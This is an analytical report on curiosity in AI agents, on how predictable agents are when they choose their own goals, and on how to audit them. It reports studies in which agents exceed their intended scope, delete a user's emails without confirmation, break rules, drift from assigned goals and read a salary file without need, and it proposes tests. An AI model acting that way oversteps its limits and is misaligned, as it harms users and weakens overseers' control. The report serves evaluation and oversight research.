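Agents with the creative prompt wrote four times as many notes as those with the minimal prompt, which gave only the rules. They also neglected to look for food and hardly reproduced, so the population barely outlived its founders. Their notes were no more original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each note with earlier ones and rated about 0.4% as moderately or highly novel under both prompts. However, the creative runs probably produced only about a thousand notes in total, so their percentage may depend on a handful of notes.

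The comparison lacks a neutral baseline. The minimal prompt itself invites exploration, and even the agents given only the rules received personality scores, including one for openness that ran from "conventional" to "curious". Exploration was common under all the prompts, probably because the agents had to find food, a reason to explore that the agent in the file system didn't have.

### Training a curious character

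Developers can train a curious manner into a model's weights, where a user can't delete it. Anthropic introduced what it calls "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024, aiming for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. So when Claude Mythos Preview opened a conversation by saying it was curious, the remark may have been a product of this training. The same training might also lead a model to look for information, but that needs a separate test.

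Ordinary training may have a similar effect without anyone aiming for it. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The trained versions rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, the broad trait closest to curiosity, and their repeated answers varied less for most traits. Part of the change may be due to the trained models answering the questionnaire as asked, since a model without this training only continues the text.

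Some researchers use neither prompts nor further training and instead change a model's activations while it runs. They find a direction *v* that separates text showing a trait from text without it, then add a multiple of that direction at some layer:

new activation = old activation + α × *v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Han and colleagues mention work on such "persona vectors" for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Researchers could probably construct a curiosity vector from curious and incurious replies, but it might capture only style, such as an eager tone and a question at the end. They would have to check whether applying the vector also makes an agent pick more informative files.

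Wang and colleagues worry that a model with a stronger drive for information might get around its safety rules to find forbidden material. A curious tone alone wouldn't create that risk.

### Self-questioning and longer answers

Copying a curious style can still be useful. Wang and colleagues tested self-questioning, in which a model generates questions such as "Why" and "What if" and answers them as it works towards a solution. The tests used mathematics problems and DetectBench, a set of puzzles that require combining clues from a story.

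The researchers changed only the prompt for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained three open models on examples of reasoning with plain steps, steps with self-correction, or self-questioning. Further training rewarded correct answers in the required format. The table shows accuracy on DetectBench, with average tokens per answer in brackets.

| | Plain steps | Self-correction | Self-questioning |
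|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (prompt) | 42.8% (243) | – | 45.2% (476) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (prompt) | 68.6% (430) | – | 70.3% (601) |
| Llama 3 8B (training) | 48.3% (387) | 52.7% (490) | 58.5% (618) |
| Gemma 3 12B (training) | 56.2% (549) | 55.8% (583) | 61.9% (716) |
| Qwen2.5 7B (training) | 54.5% (511) | 56.4% (555) | 64.0% (633) |

Self-questioning gave the best result for every model, including on the mathematics problems. It also always produced the longest answers, and writing more gives a model more room to work things out.

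For Llama, length could explain the whole gain on DetectBench. Accuracy rises by 4.3 points per 100 extra tokens from plain steps to self-correction and by 4.5 from self-correction to self-questioning, so the questions add almost nothing beyond what the extra length would predict. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate more than doubles, from 4.4 to 9.8 points per 100 tokens, so something besides length probably helped.

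The self-questioning may not have caused the result, because GPT-4o wrote the self-questioning examples by reworking the plain ones and could have improved the reasoning along with the style. The plain examples had room for improvement. In one from DetectBench, a cook doubles his noodles eight times and ends up with 128 strands, although one strand doubled eight times makes 256.

The prompting results avoid that problem, but the gains are small. GPT-4o-mini's extra 2.4 points amount to about nine of the 367 test problems, and its answers were almost twice as long. The self-questioning prompt also told the model that it was "smart". A fairer comparison would have GPT-4o rewrite the plain reasoning at the same length, but as statements instead of questions.

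### The people behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days its agents were debating whether they were conscious and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left to themselves.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. On Moltbook the standard interval is at least four hours. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this rhythm to separate self-started activity from posts that a person had prompted. For each account, Li calculated:

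coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2. Li counts an account as autonomous below 0.5 and as human-influenced above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Regular timing is an imperfect sign of independence, though. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and decides at random, half the time, to post. Its coefficient is about 0.7, too high to count as autonomous, although nobody has intervened. To get below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes, so the method is less likely to count a selective agent as autonomous. A person's script, on the other hand, can post regularly enough to qualify. The accounts that Li calls autonomous posted a median of about 11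 times a day, while an agent that checks the site every four hours has only six chances a day to post.

Li's main check on the method is an outage of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people were operating them. But the outage itself makes an account's timing look irregular. For example, nineteen gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. Unless Li excluded the outage from the calculation, a perfectly regular agent that came back quickly could count as human-influenced. Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that the regular agents returned before the human-operated ones, which contradicts this interpretation.

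Li also finds that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account. However, Li had timing data for the first posters of only four of the six themes, and so few accounts count as autonomous that four picked at random would include none about half the time. Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Li reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a security flaw let people post as any of them. The much-quoted phrase "my human" came from the site's own suggestions to agents.

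Even when an agent starts a post itself, a person may have chosen the subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, leaving it varying degrees of freedom. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers wrote rules telling one test agent to start new threads, choose its own topics and "Take initiative". Someone who saw only that agent's posts might well think it was curious.

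Owners also affect whether an agent keeps finding new subjects. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook. The agents wrote about a much narrower range of subjects than Reddit users did, and they typically became more repetitive over their first weeks. The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why a minority of agents stayed varied.

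Of the 35 surveyed owners with more varied agents, 24 said originality was one of the qualities they looked for, compared with 7 of the other 18. The two groups adjusted their agents about equally often, but 13 of 33 owners of more varied agents had changed the model settings, tools or information sources in their latest adjustment, compared with 1 of 17 in the other group. One owner talked with his agent at length about books that had influenced him, which he described as giving it "a library card". Another widened his agent's subject from food prices to finance when it began to repeat itself.

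These are small groups of volunteers, and an owner may come to value originality after seeing it in an agent. Still, a reader of the posts can't tell whether an agent looks for new subjects itself or its owner keeps supplying them.

### Descriptions change more easily than choices

Several results suggest that prompts cannot produce every behaviour. If they could, tests of curiosity would measure only the prompt. When told to be curious, the Llama model in Borah, Jin and Mihalcea's study described itself as curious but never asked a question. In the potion game, GPT-5 and Qwen3 still made the same potion over and over when given a student persona.

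Han and colleagues' full results are a little more mixed than their averages. They worded each persona in three ways, and all three wordings strongly changed the models' self-ratings. Under most wordings, an agreeable persona had little effect on whether models gave in to the user, but at least one wording produced a small, statistically clear change. A persona with strong self-control had no clear effect on risk-taking in the card game under any wording.

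The prompts that changed behaviour mostly named specific actions. Nachkov and colleagues told their agent to read and summarise files, and the creative prompt in *TerraLingua* included instructions to experiment and to combine notes. By contrast, "agreeable" and "a curious student" describe a character, and the model has to infer what that character would do. This would fit Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that statements about a specific task predict behaviour better than broad traits do. But the experiments used different models and tasks, so testing this would require trying both kinds of prompt on one model and measuring its self-ratings and its choices.

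Nor is a habit that survives a change of persona necessarily curiosity, as GPT-5's devotion to a single potion shows.

### Testing for more than a curious style

To test whether an agent seeks information, an evaluator can change the conditions around one choice. Suppose the agent is summarising a folder of forty files. The evaluator adds a maintenance log showing when the server restarts, which is information the summary doesn't need.

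The evaluator first runs the test with several prompts that mean the same thing, because a result from one wording may not hold under another. In the public-service folders, rewording an open prompt could change an agent's behaviour a great deal. If the agent opens the log under only one wording, the result reflects that wording more than the agent's own tendencies.

Next, the evaluator removes every invitation to explore, such as "be curious", from the prompt, any personality file, the tool descriptions and the agent's saved notes. Nobody can delete character training this way, but a developer can run the test on a version of the model from before that training.

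Getting the information should also use up something the agent needs. The evaluator could give the agent a limited number of steps and deduct three for opening the log. Unlike a bonus, steps are necessary for finishing the summary. The evaluator deducts the same number for opening a file that is clearly labelled as a copy of one the agent has already read. An agent that opens the log more often than the copy, and opens it less often as the deduction grows, is treating the information as worth something, whereas one that opens both equally often has a habit of opening files. Making an action use up a resource can also discourage filler. When agents in *TerraLingua* had to use energy for each note, the share of notes rated highly novel rose from 0.21% to 0.98%, although the notes became simpler on average.

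Finally, the evaluator checks whether the answer changes what the agent does later. The log gives the restart time as midnight in half the runs and noon in the other half. Once the agent has finished the summary and the log is no longer available, the evaluator asks it to schedule a backup. If the agent used what it read, it will avoid midnight in the first set of runs and noon in the second. Engländer's agents often found useful information and ignored it, so opening the log isn't enough to pass.

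The request has to be a surprise, because if the agent knew about the backup in advance, reading the log would be sensible preparation rather than a sign of curiosity. An agent that fails this last check may still have been curious when it opened the log, just as a person may look something up and then forget it.

The evaluator can repeat the test of whether the agent will give up steps to read a file, using the salary file instead of the log. If the agent keeps giving up steps to read salaries when nobody has invited it to and it has no use for them, it needs tighter access limits before anyone lets it work in the folder unsupervised.

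## Whether self-chosen goals make agents harder to predict

An assigned task helps an owner predict roughly what an agent left alone with files and tools will do. An agent told to summarise forty files will probably read some of them, write a page or two and stop. If the agent chooses its own goal, the owner has less to go on. Researchers who study open-endedness have developed this worry into a formal argument, which shows that forecasts about open-ended systems go out of date. It doesn't show that new forecasts are poor or that harm is hard to foresee, and the data on real agents are too indirect to settle either question.

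### What a known goal tells an observer

Attributing a goal to an agent helps people predict its behaviour, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, but it helps more with predicting the outcome than the actions that lead to it. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can predict every action of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goal, because anyone who could predict all its decisions could also make them and would therefore be just as smart. This rules out only perfect, step-by-step prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance. People may also be able to predict the outcome. For example, the developers of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, didn't know which moves it would make, but they expected it to try to win, and it won.

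When an agent chooses its own goal, the observer has to guess the destination too. If *G* is the goal and *A* the actions that follow, the total uncertainty is:

*H*(*G*, *A*) = *H*(*G*) + *H*(*A* | *G*)

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the goal, and the second is the uncertainty about the actions once the goal is known. If a user assigns the goal and the agent accepts it, the first term is zero. Letting the agent choose adds only the observer's uncertainty about its choice, which may be very small. In the potion game that Molinaro and colleagues used, the uncertainty about a single choice could have been up to 2.58 bits. But an observer who had watched a few of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs could have predicted its favourite potion in the rest.

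The second term can also change in either direction. An agent that sets itself an easy exercise may be easier to follow than one struggling with a hard assignment.

### Novelty and learnability

The formal argument starts from open-endedness. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) express this property as two inequalities in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and predicts the one at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over chance events.

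The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* such that:

E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In other words, an observer who stops learning at time *t* will always meet harder artifacts further on. The system is learnable if, for all times *t* < *t′* < *T*:

E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Because they are learnable, an observer who has seen more of the system's past artifacts can better predict any given one.

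Requiring both novelty and learnability excludes noise. In the noisy-TV problem, the static is learnable only while the observer is working out its statistics. After that, every frame is equally hard to predict, so the static isn't novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

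One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. During training, it produced versions that won with moves human professionals would rarely choose. People who studied its play improved their results against it, yet it kept finding ways to beat them. Hughes and colleagues did not consider the language models of 2024 open-ended, because developers trained them on fixed data, and an observer who had learned the patterns in that data would eventually stop being surprised. They allowed an exception for a model that recombines ideas in its context and has some outside check on the results. An agent that runs experiments and saves notes is closer to that exception than a plain chatbot.

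### The step to unpredictability

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to AI safety in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They assume that the observer gave a higher probability to artifacts with a lower loss. Novelty then implies that, whatever the observer knows at time *t*, some later artifact will seem less probable than the ones before it. They conclude that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable", which limits people's ability to anticipate harm. They contrast these systems with an agent that has a fixed reward, which observers can at least expect to favour actions that earn more reward. Hughes and colleagues have a similar concern and describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

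The mathematics has a small gap, because a lower loss means a higher probability for a single artifact, but a lower average loss doesn't always mean a higher average probability. Suppose the observer always gives one artifact a probability of 1/4, which is a surprise of 2 bits, and gives a later artifact a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/64 the other half. The later artifact has a higher average surprise, at 3.5 bits, but also a higher average probability, at about 0.26. Sheth and colleagues could fix this by stating their conclusion in terms of surprise, so the gap is no reason to reject the argument.

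Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, connect the difficulty of predicting agents to the difficulty of controlling programs that search for new designs or agents without a fixed target. A developer who wants a particular result usually rewards it directly. In an open-ended search, the developer sets general incentives and hopes that something valuable emerges, and the agents that emerge may have aims of their own. Their main example is evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. They compare the developer to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product. Tighter control might prevent useful discoveries as well as dangerous ones.

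Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility of prediction. Small early differences can have large effects, but an open-ended search may also have "attractors", meaning patterns that it keeps falling into. The evidence they cite from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were trying to fix. When Ko and Geiping's language models talked to themselves, they fell into habits whatever the topic, which suggests that some conversations have attractors too.

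### Old forecasts and new ones

The novelty condition concerns an observer who stopped learning at time *t*, which is not how anyone would want to supervise an agent. A simple example shows how much this matters. Take a number that goes up or down by 1 at random every week. The best forecast is always its current value, and the average squared error of a forecast made *k* weeks ahead is *k*:

| Last week observed | Error for week 11 | Error for week 20 | Error for week 40 |
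|---|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Week 19 | – | 1 | 21 |
| Week 39 | – | – | 1 |

The errors grow along each row, so the process is novel, and shrink down each column, so it is learnable. This rather dull process is therefore open-ended by the definition. But an observer who keeps watching makes the same small error each week when forecasting the next. If the weekly steps gradually got smaller, those forecasts would improve over time, while a forecast made in week 10 would still get worse the further ahead it reached.

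Novelty therefore makes forecasts become outdated. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before deployment, and Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation. But it is no reason to expect that someone with an up-to-date record will be bad at predicting the agent's next move.

Learnability counts against their conclusion, because it means that a longer record makes a system easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues say that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. When a Go program's style becomes too strange for an average player to learn from, the program is no longer open-ended for that player. An agent that people could never learn to predict, however long they studied it, would fall outside the definition. But learnability is only a condition for calling a system open-ended, and a real agent may not meet it.

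### What the observer wants to predict

The observer also chooses what counts as an error. Hughes and colleagues treat the features of an artifact as interesting if the observer decides they are useful to learn about. The owner of the agent with forty files might want to predict the type of action (reading, writing or running code), the content of what it writes, or whether it will open the salary file. An agent can be novel in one respect but not in others. If it writes a daily essay on increasingly surprising subjects, the content is hard to predict, but the type of action is always the same.

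Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent will open the salary file, also cannot exceed 1 bit. A forecaster who always says 50% has a surprise of exactly 1 bit whichever answer turns out to be right, however strange the essays become.

An observer cannot predict an agent's exact wording even when a person assigns the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on the same 19 tasks. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. If predicting an agent meant foreseeing its exact text, almost every agent would be unpredictable.

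Open-endedness is also different from choosing one's own goal. AlphaGo was open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' standard, although its goal was always to win at Go. Many of the agents on Moltbook had some freedom over what to write about, but they typically became more repetitive over their first weeks. One early warning that Sheth and colleagues cite is an agent that deleted a user's emails after the instruction to ask for confirmation had dropped out of its working memory. The failure was serious and the user didn't expect it, but the agent was pursuing a task and had not invented a goal.

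### Harm in the unexpected part

Sheth and colleagues would probably reply that the harm may lie in the part nobody can foresee. They imagine a system that produces one scientific discovery after another, most of them benign, until one makes a dangerous biological agent possible. An observer could have predicted that the system would write up a discovery, but that prediction would not have helped.

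This is a strong reply. Low uncertainty isn't the same as safety. If one report in a thousand is dangerous, a forecaster who always predicts a harmless report will be right 99.9% of the time, and the uncertainty is only about 0.01 bits, but the one wrong forecast may matter more than all the correct ones.

But the reply needs an assumption about harm that novelty doesn't supply. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as the harm an observer expects from it:

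risk = E[harm of the artifact | what the observer knows at time *t*]

Sheth and colleagues describe a failure in which an observer's estimate of the risk is acceptable for one artifact and too high for a later one. In their formula, the same observer makes both estimates at the same time, so the observer already expects the later artifact to be dangerous. It would be more worrying if the estimate were low and the actual harm high. Novelty allows that case but doesn't make it likely, because a very surprising artifact can do no damage. When they discuss human values, Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a similar failure doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

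How often surprising content is harmful depends mostly on what the agent can make and where its output goes. An agent that designs proteins has many more ways to cause harm than one that can only write essays in one folder. Sheth and colleagues similarly accept looser limits for art and games than for drug discovery.

### Uncertainty in the public-service folders

The public-service study by Kozachek and Srivastava allows a rough check of the claim, because the same ten models worked in the same folders with open prompts and with an assigned summary. Kozachek and Srivastava don't calculate how uncertain a forecaster would be, so the figures below are this report's own, calculated from their published rates. The formula is the same as for the literary quotations, with two possible outcomes: the next run produces something or it doesn't.

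| | Runs that produced something | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts, model unknown | 18.7% | 0.70 bits |
| Open prompts, model known | 0% to 90%, depending on the model | 0.38 bits on average |
| Summary task, model unknown | 86.0% | 0.58 bits |

A forecaster who doesn't know which model is running is slightly less certain when agents choose for themselves (0.70 bits of uncertainty) than when they are given a task (0.58 bits). Learning which model is running removes 0.32 of the 0.70 bits, which is almost half of the uncertainty and nearly three times the gap between the two conditions. The remaining 0.38 bits don't show that agents are more predictable without a task, because the 0.58 figure is for a forecaster who doesn't know the model. Knowing the model would presumably lower the task figure too, but the paper doesn't report the rates needed to calculate by how much.

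The uncertainty also varies widely around the average. Much of the predictability comes from models that consistently did almost nothing, such as GPT-4.1-mini, whose uncertainty is 0.05 bits. The uncertainty is 0.92 bits for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to a coin flip.

"Produced something" is also a coarse outcome, because it treats an empty file and a report with the wrong budget as the same result. Kozachek and Srivastava sorted the files left at the end of each run into five categories, which raises the uncertainty across all the models from 0.70 to 1.05 bits.

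The finer categories matter most for the strongest agent. When the prompt asked agents to see what needed doing, five of the models wrote nothing in any run, so the uncertainty about them is zero. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is 1.67 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32. A forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that this model would work on one of the planted problems. But 21 of the 49 runs in which it wrote something specific left a file that contradicted the records. This fits Sheth and colleagues' likely reply rather well, since the type of action was predictable and the harmful part was in the content. The result doesn't show that choosing the work caused the errors, because Sonnet 4.5 never did the assigned summary.

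### From one environment to another

A forecast is more useful if it still holds in a new setting. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked the ten models by their behaviour in the nearly empty folder and again in the folders with records. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.79 for producing something, 0.64 for boundary probing, and only 0.19 for reading the records.

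The first figure is less impressive than it looks because six of the ten models produced nothing in the nearly empty folder, so that test could not rank them against one another. It correctly identified the three most productive models, but Qwen2.5 7B, one of the six, produced something in 18.3% of runs with records. Rates can also change a lot while ranks stay similar. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 21.6 percentage points and Llama's fell by 15.4.

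The figure for reading may be partly due to poor measurement, because the nearly empty folder had only two files to read beyond the introductory ones, compared with nine to eleven in the others. Even so, using behavior in the nearly empty folder to predict which models would read the records would have worked little better than guessing. Someone worried about the salary file would need to test models in a folder that contains a similar file.

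Some of the variation is unrelated to the setting. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one open prompt with the same files in the city budget folder, the ranking of models by production had a correlation of 0.85 with the original, not much higher than 0.79. Nine of the ten models kept their most common outcome, but Llama went from producing something in 53% of its 15 runs to 100%. Its output was still nearly all filler, as it was under every rewording they tried, so it was easier to predict what Llama would write than how often it would write.

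### When people leave the goal out

Other studies have compared clear requests with vague or incomplete ones. These experiments show how predictability changes when the instructions leave more to the agent, although an agent interpreting a vague request is guessing what somebody else wants rather than choosing its own goal.

Agents vary a good deal even with a clear assignment. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten identical runs on the same question. Any fair comparison with agents that choose their own goals has to use this variation as its baseline.

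Agents' actions vary more between runs when requests are vague. Yagubyan compared pairs of runs by the sequence of tools the agent used and by the details it entered, such as dates and search terms. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of the tool sequences fell from 0.89 with clear tasks to 0.79 with vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The similarity of the details fell further, from 0.72 to 0.52. Part of this second drop comes from the first, because the measure counts the details as completely different whenever the tools differ. There were also only four vague tasks. Still, the results suggest that vagueness affects the details an agent enters more than its choice of tools. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer instructions made agents succeed more consistently across repeated runs.

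Yagubyan considers the differences in detail harmless because they had no clear link to whether the agent completed the task correctly. That may be true of a search term, but a different address on an email could matter a great deal.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, come closest to testing a missing goal. They took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time, then ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four different agent programs. They always judged the result against the original task and its original rules:

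| | Completed the task | Followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

Agents given no goal seldom completed the intended task, since nobody had described it to them. The share of runs in which an agent broke a rule rose from 1.3% with a goal to 7.5% without one. By the same formula as before, uncertainty about whether an agent would break a rule grew from 0.10 to 0.38 bits. This is the best evidence that leaving out a goal makes harm harder to foresee, although these agents were guessing at a missing task rather than inventing their own projects.

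Leaving out the rules had a far larger effect. Agents then broke them in more than 95% of runs. The researchers had supplied tools that encouraged violations, and an observer who knew this would easily have predicted them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, also found behavior that was both predictable and harmful. They gave agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 routine jobs on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, and changed only the wording of the request. When the wording made the intended action unclear, the agents acted less often, in 58.5% of runs instead of 72.3%. But when they did act, they went beyond the intended scope 66.3% of the time instead of 47.3%. When the request didn't identify the target, as with "the old one", they went too far in 87.0% of the runs in which they acted, up from 31.4%. Because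 going too far had become so common, the uncertainty about whether an acting agent would do so fell from 0.90 to 0.56 bits.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would let an agent choose its own goals in a folder, record them, and then assign the same goals to fresh copies of the agent in identical copies of the folder. Any difference in predictability would then come from who chose the goals. If the goals were not matched, they could explain the difference themselves, because people assign different goals from the ones that agents choose. An agent that always sets itself easy exercises, for example, would seem predictable for that reason alone.

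Forecasters, either people or other models, would write down probabilities before each run. They would answer questions about the type of action, the content and the harm separately:

| | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Will the agent write a file, run code or only read? |
| Content | Which of these ten subjects will it work on? |
| Harm | Will it open the salary file, or write something that contradicts the records? |

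The penalty for each forecast could be the forecaster's surprise, in bits, at what happened. A forecaster who says there is an 80% chance that the agent will write a file gets a penalty of 0.32 bits if it does and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. In some of the free runs, the forecasters would learn the agent's goal as soon as it chose one and then forecast again. The improvement would show how much of their error came from not knowing the goal.

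To test learnability, the researchers would give some forecasters no earlier runs to study, others ten and others a hundred. To test novelty, they would ask for forecasts about the next day and the next month, and see how quickly the forecasts go out of date. An experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose for open-ended search could measure how much error is unavoidable. The researchers would stop a run partway, copy its complete state, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. Differences between the copies would come from chance, so no forecaster could predict them.

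Harm would be the hardest part to score because it may be rare. Even if an agent does nothing harmful in 300 runs, its true rate of harm could be as high as 1%. The study would therefore need many runs, and the folder would need to contain some tempting opportunities to do harm.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how predictable agents are with self-chosen and assigned goals. Huang and colleagues varied the goal but didn't let agents choose their own, and Kozachek and Srivastava included both open prompts and an assigned task but collected no forecasts. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by how well people predict a system, but they don't report an experiment. A first attempt needn't cost much. Kozachek and Srivastava spent about $120 on their 2,400 runs and have released the records, so forecasters could study half of a model's runs and try to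 predict the rest. Forecasts matter most for stronger models and longer runs, which would cost more to test.

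## Auditing an agent that chooses its own goals

Suppose an agent works overnight in the folder of forty files, and a reviewer reads the log the next morning. The agent read the salary file, wrote a program to compare two budgets and left a four-page report. If the owner had asked for a short summary of the project, the reviewer could object that the summary didn't need salaries, that nobody wanted the budgets compared, and that the report was too long. But if the owner had written only "Do what you want", none of these objections would hold, because each compares an action with a purpose the owner never gave.

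When an agent chooses its own goals, a reviewer can still check whether it followed fixed rules and whether its work contains errors, such as a wrong budget figure. But without an assigned task, the reviewer can't judge whether an action the rules allow was unnecessary or out of scope. There are usually many such actions, because owners often give an agent access to a whole folder to avoid the tedium of setting forty separate permissions, and rely on the task to keep it to the relevant files.

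Professional judgment doesn't easily fill the gap. In the public-service study, Kozachek and Srivastava asked practitioners with doctorates in information systems to rate runs using a written scheme. On the 59 runs that two people rated, kappa for agreement was 0.12 on system security, barely better than chance, and 0.36 on how much substance the agent's work had. Kappa can be low when few runs raise a problem, but a reviewer would still want a firmer standard to check against.

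### Asking the agent for its goal

The simplest substitute is the agent's own account of what it is trying to do. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well such accounts match behaviour during goal drift, when agents move away from an assigned goal. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Among the available stocks, the profitable companies were the polluting ones, so the agent had to choose between the two goals.

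In one experiment, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers compared its purchases with those in an undisturbed run:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal when undisturbed − share when under pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. The generally stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case.

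Another experiment required the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including some that began with 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell a few of its old holdings. Agents generally drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them, and a reviewer who looks only for wrong actions would miss these failures to sell.

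At the end of these runs, the researchers asked each agent to state the goal it was generally following, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the answers. Models that drifted more generally stated a drifted goal more often. In the hardest condition, GPT-4o mini did so in most runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But after long periods of profit-seeking without outside pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku and stated a drifted goal less often.

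This is a better result than the curiosity questionnaires produced, but it helps an auditor less than it seems. The agents answered with all their trades still in the context, so they could have inferred a goal from what they had done. Even an honest answer would not have exposed the drift, because a reviewer who judged GPT-4o mini against its stated goal would have approved many runs in which it had abandoned its assignment. Arike and colleagues could detect the change only because they had the original instruction.

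An agent that chooses its own goal has no original instruction, but its owner can create a substitute by having the agent write down its goal before it acts and keeping a copy that the agent can't edit. The goal has to be specific. "Understand the project" would justify opening every file in the folder, but "compare the two budgets, using these five files, and stop after one page" gives a reviewer something to check. If the agent changes its goal, it records the new one and the reason for the change.

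Newer models drift less, but they don't always act on the goal they state. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the models hardly drifted. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B continued the drift. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude and Gemini usually recognised the right goal but struggled to follow it. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

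Unclear instructions caused some of this drift. GPT-5-mini drifted under a prompt that didn't mention existing holdings, but followed its goal perfectly once the prompt specified that they counted too. Still, the inherited drift suggests a risk for agents that work from saved notes, since the notes may contain a goal that an earlier run drifted into and nobody chose.

### Working backwards from the actions

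An auditor can also infer a goal from what the agent did. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent is cataloguing the folder and a 5% chance that it is looking for salaries. An agent that catalogues the files in random order has a 1 in 40 chance of opening the salary file first. Assume that one looking for salaries would open it first half the time. If the agent does open it first, the probability that it was looking for salaries becomes:

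(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.025) = 0.51

If the reviewer knows only that the agent opened the file at some point, the probability stays at 5%, because an agent with either goal would eventually open it. The order of actions can therefore matter more than the list of actions. The probability also depends on which goals the reviewer considered. An agent that always starts with the most recently edited file might open the salary file first for that reason alone, and this calculation would make the reviewer wrongly suspicious of it.

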